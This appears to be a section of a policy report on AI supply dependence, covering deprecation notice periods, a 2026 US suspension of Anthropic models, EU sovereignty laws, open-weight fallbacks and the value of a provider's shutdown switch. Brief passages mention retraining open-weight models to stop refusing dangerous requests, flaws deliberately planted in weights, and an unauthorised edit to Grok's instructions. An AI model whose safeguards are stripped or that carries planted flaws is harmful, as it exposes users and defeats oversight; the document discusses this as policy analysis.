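A fixed version also expires. According to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has historically deprecated most models around a year after release.

### What providers promise when they retire a model

Providers give more warning of a retirement than of an emergency withdrawal, but the amount varies a great deal by product.

| Product | Promised notice | A recent case |
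|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, general models | At least 6 months | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4o: 3 months |
| OpenAI's API, specialised and image models | At least 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: 6 months |
| OpenAI's API, preview models | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: about 3 months |
| Anthropic's API, public models | At least 60 days | Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| ChatGPT app | "Ample notice" for GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 15 days |

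People who used GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app had the least protection. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier assured users of ample notice, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. Software developers had access through the API for the rest of the year.

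On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API, half the six months it promises for generally available models. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but its notice list doesn't include a reason. One user of the OpenAI Developer Community forum described the shutdown as "without required notice" in the title of a post.

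A provider can change its deprecation policy during the life of a product that relies on it. Around late 2024, Anthropic promised in its *Model Deprecations* policy to give at least six months' notice of retirement for nearly all public models. It now promises 60 days. A customer who built a product on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the old policy might have planned for six months' notice, but Anthropic gave 76 days when it retired the model in October 2025.

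Anthropic now also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each model, such as June 9, 2027 for Fable 5. It labels these dates tentative, and they could not have prevented the June suspension.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could then bring an old model back, but it didn't promise to do so. It says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. The promise would also lapse if the company closed, when customers might most want the weights. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the commitment but says much remains to be done to preserve some form of access.

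Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its app can still use the model, and others can request access through the API. The company says it is not committing to doing the same for every future model.

### Exit terms

A large customer can ask for firmer terms in its own contract. The most useful term might be one that locks in the notice period in force at signing, so that a later change to the provider's website doesn't shorten it. The contract could also give the customer time to export prompts and stored conversations after an account closes, and name a person who must review a suspension within hours.

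Some arrangements are easier to make before a model is retired than after. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model past its shutdown date. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down customised versions of it, so a customer who has paid to train one should keep the training data and use it to adapt a replacement.

Customers who buy access to an AI model through another company need to check whose withdrawal dates apply. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, says it may adjust its own notice periods to follow those of providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic advises cloud customers to look up the dates for their platform instead of relying on an email.

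Negotiating these terms requires bargaining power and money for legal fees. No contract can oblige a provider to defy a government order, but a contract could still require the provider to give a refund or help the customer move to another model. A small firm that has to accept the standard terms can get much of the practical benefit by keeping its own prompts and tests, and by opening an account with a second provider before it needs one.

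## What governments can do, and the conflict with safety controls

If a foreign government orders every provider to stop serving a country, a small firm there can't protect itself by keeping an account with a second provider. The country's government might be able to negotiate over the order, or pay for an alternative large enough for the whole economy. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led many politicians to call for negotiations or for such an alternative.

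Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The practical loss was probably small, but the order showed what Washington could do. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, called Europe's dependence "something that we have always known, but never really felt".

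Governments can try to build their own systems, obtain a promise of access to foreign ones, make the dependence mutual, or rely on open-weight models.

### Building capacity at home

The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before the suspension. It consists of two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, plus a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using AI in the energy industry. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists investment targets of €200 billion for data centres, €120 billion for semiconductors, €100 billion for cloud computing and AI, and €2 billion for open-source software. The Commission hopes to attract most of this money, and in June it had not yet confirmed how it would finance the package.

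The case for spending so much is that hospitals and power grids now need cloud services, and European suppliers are losing market share. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. It also warns that decisions by foreign governments or companies could interrupt service.

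The Act would speed up permits for data centres, with the aim of tripling the EU's capacity in five to seven years. It would support research, including on frontier AI. It would also rate cloud services on four levels of sovereignty, and each member state would have to assess which public services need which level.

None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the Act on November 11, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, the Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the Act as legislation in progress. Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree on the Act before it can take effect.

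Many critics think the Act is too weak. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who founded a group that promotes European technology, called the package "very feeble". Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard, and any supplier could compete for the rest. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than change it. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at the lowest sovereignty level, because the higher levels apply only to work that helps preserve public order. The second level would still admit "sovereign cloud" services that involve the big American companies. The third generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could later exempt particular countries. The ratings also don't cover hardware.

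Some companies, mostly from outside the EU, object for the opposite reason and call the proposal discriminatory.

Even the highest sovereignty rating would not have prevented the June suspension, because the ratings cover cloud services and the order applied to Anthropic. A hospital that used Fable 5 through a wholly European cloud would have lost it when everyone else did. To keep using AI, it would have needed a model that somebody in Europe had the right to run. France's Mistral makes such models, but in June they lagged behind their American rivals. Mistral was then reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $23.2 billion, about a fortieth of Anthropic's.

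Wachter doubts that Europe should try to match the American companies. If the gap in ability is only a few percentage points, closing it may not be worth the cost, and smaller models need less electricity and smaller data centres. This seems right for keeping services running, because a backup only has to do the essential work. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested sharing the cost by pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and the UK. Even then, most of the chips would come from one American company, and data centres that open in 2032 would be too late to help if access were cut off in 2027.

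### A promise of access

The G7 countries discussed a cheaper and faster remedy within days of the suspension. In Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), three diplomats described a possible exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that the talks, on the sidelines of the summit in Evian, France, were mainly with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who had signed the order three days earlier.

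Supporters thought that keeping these models from allies was itself dangerous. Mythos 5 is good at finding software flaws, and governments wanted to use such models to protect energy, water and health networks, as Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) explains. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that European use of the best models served both sides because their financial systems are connected, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A partner country would also get the strongest models without having to build them.

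The scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended. President Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). When the controls ended two weeks later, the same decision restored access to Fable 5 for foreign and American customers, but it gave foreign customers no right to keep that access.

A promise of this kind protects a country only if it is hard to cancel. If the Commerce Department could remove a partner by sending another letter, the partner would be little safer than before, and might have given something up to get on the list. The scheme would also leave out most of the world. Unequal treatment caused resentment even within the G7. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

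A copy of the weights in a partner's own data centre would be a firmer guarantee, if the two governments agreed in advance when the partner could run it. But it would also give spies another place to steal the weights from, and the developer might reasonably refuse.

### Managed interdependence

In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue that no country, not even the United States or China, can develop AI entirely alone, because each depends on others for some of the chips, materials, data or skills. They recommend that countries seek control where it is feasible and worth the cost, and manage the remaining dependence through partnerships. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries" and defines sovereignty partly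 as the ability to make real choices while depending on others.

The strategy relies on each side having something the other needs. Europe's best example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only commercial supplier of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. But if ASML stopped selling to American customers, the machines they already own would keep working for some time, so the damage would build up over months or years. By contrast, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours. Mutual dependence may therefore discourage a long embargo without preventing a short one. Farrell and Newman's objection that these networks are usually lopsided also applies.

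Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings report, thinks the United States has its own reasons for restraint. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for other suppliers. The Obama administration responded by declassifying documents, appointing independent experts to review its practices, and issuing a directive that added safeguards on foreign intelligence. Technology companies began publishing how many data requests they received.

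Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, recommends a similar approach to AI, including safety reviews with allies and a law that sets up a regular process for reviewing new models. At the time, 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, so American companies could lose customers.

The Snowden case shows that a government can limit its own powers when its industry is suffering, but also that such limits do little to restore trust. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

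Partnership can also leave most of the dependence in place. Since early 2026 the United States has offered to help other countries build "sovereign AI" with American technology. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that the partners decide how to configure and use these systems, while the chips, leading models and cloud services remain American or under American control. This arrangement would give a partner some protection from unannounced changes to settings, but very little from an export order.

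### Relying on open-weight models

Open-weight models are now close to the best hosted ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that as of December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These figures come from an index of benchmark scores, and the gap varies by subject. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

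Three months matters little to a government that wants a fallback. The bigger problem is that the best models come from China. Since April, the Republican chairs of two US House committees have been investigating American companies that use them, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

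In their November report, described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the House chairmen acknowledge that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise. They still consider the trend a security risk, and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

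Slanted answers and deliberately planted flaws are the more serious of these concerns, because they would be in the weights from the start and could be very hard to find. Andrew Garbarino, one of the two chairs, warned of "long-term dependence on adversary-controlled technology", according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. But Beijing can't switch off a copy that runs on Airbnb's own servers, and a properly isolated copy doesn't send data to China. Under the ban the chairs propose, a federal contractor would lose a working model because of its own government rather than the provider, which would be disruptive if removing a model really does take years.

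China could also stop exporting its newest models. On October 16, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Future open-source exports would need a licence, but the procedure would be simplified. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft doesn't cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website, an app or an API, the kind of access that Lutnick's order blocked.

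Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, but a developer or government can withhold the next version. Suppose China released no more open-weight models after today. A firm that uses Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it until an American open model overtook it. If American developers continued at their present pace, the firm would go from three months behind the best closed models to six, and stay there. If everyone stopped publishing weights, the firm would be 15 months behind after a year. The old model could still do the same tasks, but its training data would not cover recent events and the developer would no longer fix its faults.

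### Continuity rules for critical suppliers

Governments can also require essential businesses to prepare for the loss of a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, does this for banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm that uses an outside technology service for a critical function must have a tested plan for leaving it and a contract that requires the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period. These rules would probably cover a hosted model that screens a bank's payments for fraud.

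DORA requires a bank to prepare for a cutoff whatever the cause, including a government order, and its detailed rules require firms to plan for political instability in a supplier's home country. But DORA can't make an American provider defy an American order, so the promised transition period might be useless when the bank needed it. European supervisors can inspect suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

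DORA also doesn't apply to hospitals or emergency dispatch desks. In its case for the new Act, the European Commission notes that DORA is limited to finance. The new Act's risk assessments would cover public services such as emergency management. Extending DORA's planning duties to those services would be much cheaper than building data centres, and would also help with outages. However, hospitals would have to pay for staff and drills, and they wouldn't get a better model to fall back on.

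### The power to stop a dangerous model

The control that let Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in an evening is also useful for safety. OpenAI used it when an update made GPT-4o encourage impulsive behaviour, and Anthropic used it to put a stricter classifier in front of Fable 5. In each case, the company changed one system and the fix reached every user.

A developer that finds a similar fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the fault will keep the old one. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing power than the original training. The developer doesn't know who has copies, and no court order could retrieve them all.

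| Strategy | What it protects against | Main weakness | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity | Foreign orders, if both the model and the cloud are domestic | Slow and expensive; imported chips | The home government and the domestic provider |
| Promise of access | Foreign orders, while the promise holds | The foreign government may cancel it | The foreign government and provider |
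| Managed interdependence | Long embargoes more than sudden cutoffs | Unequal bargaining power | The foreign government and provider, perhaps after consulting allies |
| Open weights | Withdrawal of, or silent changes to, copies already downloaded | Hidden flaws; later versions may not come | Each holder, for its own copy only |

If a country builds and hosts its own models, they can still be shut off, but that power falls under the country's own law. Models with open weights can't be shut off centrally, which protects users well but worries people concerned about misuse.

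The value of the switch depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones. If open models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability six or seven months after the best hosted models, restricting a hosted model gives defenders a useful head start of about that long to repair their software. To extend it, the United States would have to persuade Chinese developers not to publish their weights. China's commerce ministry says preventing misuse is one aim of its draft controls, so the two governments may have some common ground.

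Central control also has dangers. When someone at xAI edited Grok's instructions without approval, the edit affected users everywhere, as a safety fix would, because xAI controlled those instructions centrally. A company running its own copy of a model would have been unaffected. People who defend provider control as a safety measure have to assume that the provider, its staff and its government will mostly use it well.

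The conflict is less severe for fallbacks than for the newest models. A dispatch desk that needs to handle 90 units of work a day doesn't need a model with expert hacking ability. A government could keep older open-weight models for essential services while providers keep the most capable models behind their own safeguards. This works only while the older models are reasonably safe to release. As models improve, even year-old ones will be capable of more harm, and the compromise will be harder to defend.

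### When a society can't afford to switch off

Dependence can also make the off switch useless, because nobody dares to press it. Suppose regulators think there is a 10% chance that a model will cause £40 billion of damage in the next ten days if it keeps running. The expected damage is £4 billion. Suppose also that £1 billion of work a day passes through the model. By the loss formula, switching it off for ten days costs

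£1 billion × (1 − F) × 10,

where F is the share of the work that people can still do without it. If F is 90%, switching it off costs £1 billion and the regulators should do it. If F has fallen to 20%, it costs £8 billion, and they would need to be more than 20% sure of the danger before stopping made sense. The model is equally dangerous in both cases. In this example, F has to stay above 60% for the regulators to act on a one-in-ten chance.

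These figures are invented, and real officials would know less about the odds. They might also wait longer than the arithmetic implies, because a shutdown would cause immediate losses that people would blame on them, while nobody may ever notice a disaster they prevented.

There is little direct evidence yet on whether dependence makes it harder to withdraw an unsafe model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it to paying subscribers within days because many of them complained. OpenAI hadn't removed the model for safety reasons, and it might have kept it offline if it had. The June 2026 suspension was easier because little depended on the two models yet, so it doesn't show that the US government would switch off a model that hospitals and payroll offices had used for five years.

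Banks are a closer parallel. In 2008, governments rescued several large ones because they thought letting them collapse would be worse. Regulators then made big banks write plans for closing down in an orderly way. Governments could require something similar of a provider whose model handles emergency calls or payments, and have each essential customer show how it would manage for a month without the model. The regular practice and spare staff that protect an organisation from a wrongful cutoff would then also limit the harm from a justified one.

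### Limits on the power to withdraw

Published rules, notice, a right of appeal and time limits on emergency powers would make a provider's power less arbitrary in Pettit's sense. Each would have affected the 2026 cases differently.

Notice works for decisions that can wait, such as retiring a model, raising its price or dropping a group of customers. A legal minimum of six months for retirements would cost providers some money but have little effect on safety, if they could still act at once in an emergency. Under DORA, financial regulators can already order banks, as a last resort, to suspend their use of a critical supplier, but they must give the banks time to carry out their exit plans. For a fast-moving danger, that delay could defeat the purpose. If a model is closing because it helps people break into computers, a month's notice also gives those people a month to keep using it.

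Published rules would have made more difference in June. If a published test had applied to every provider, the government would have had to either restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities too or leave Fable 5 unrestricted. The government could still keep the details of a particular jailbreak secret. A rule requiring orders to be practical to carry out would also have helped the Americans who lost access even though the order didn't cover them.

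Published rules suit providers' own safeguards too, as Anthropic accepted when it made the hidden one in Fable 5 visible.

An appeal doesn't have to delay a stop, because the review can come afterwards. For a closed account like Belo's, a person with authority to restore it could review the case within a couple of hours. Banned users would file many hopeless appeals, so the provider might reserve the fast review for businesses with many staff or essential work. Appeals against governments can take too long to help, as Legion's lawsuit did.

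An automatic time limit avoids that problem because the customer doesn't have to sue. For example, an emergency order could lapse after seven days unless officials showed their evidence to an independent reviewer with security clearance. Under that rule, the June order would have come up for review on June 19. If the reviewer had found the evidence too weak, Fable 5 could have returned up to 12 days earlier than it did. But if the Commerce Department was right about the danger, the model would have returned before Anthropic had finished the new classifier. A reviewer could reduce that risk by allowing a short extension for a specific repair.

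Time limits on government orders can become a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. To avoid this, an order concerning AI would need a reviewer who sometimes refuses to renew it, and a heavier burden of proof at each renewal.

Seven days is also far too long for a dispatch desk. Essential services could register in advance to keep restricted access during an emergency, with closer monitoring. Lutnick's June 26 letter allowed such access for selected organisations, but it came two weeks late. Each exemption gives attackers a possible way in, and many exemptions would recreate the problem of a model that nobody can switch off. Registration should require a tested fallback so that the exemption can be brief.

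These limits would mainly bind governments that accept them. A US law could protect foreign customers, but they couldn't vote on whether to keep it. The trusted partners talks would have been a natural place to ask for published criteria and a prompt review, which the US government might have found easier to grant than permanent access.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can stop all the copies. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service and release the weights six months later if nothing serious had gone wrong. Amazon's researchers reported the fault in Fable 5 within three days of its release, so even a short delay would catch some problems. Users would get a fallback half a year out of date, about as far behind as the best American open-weight model is now.
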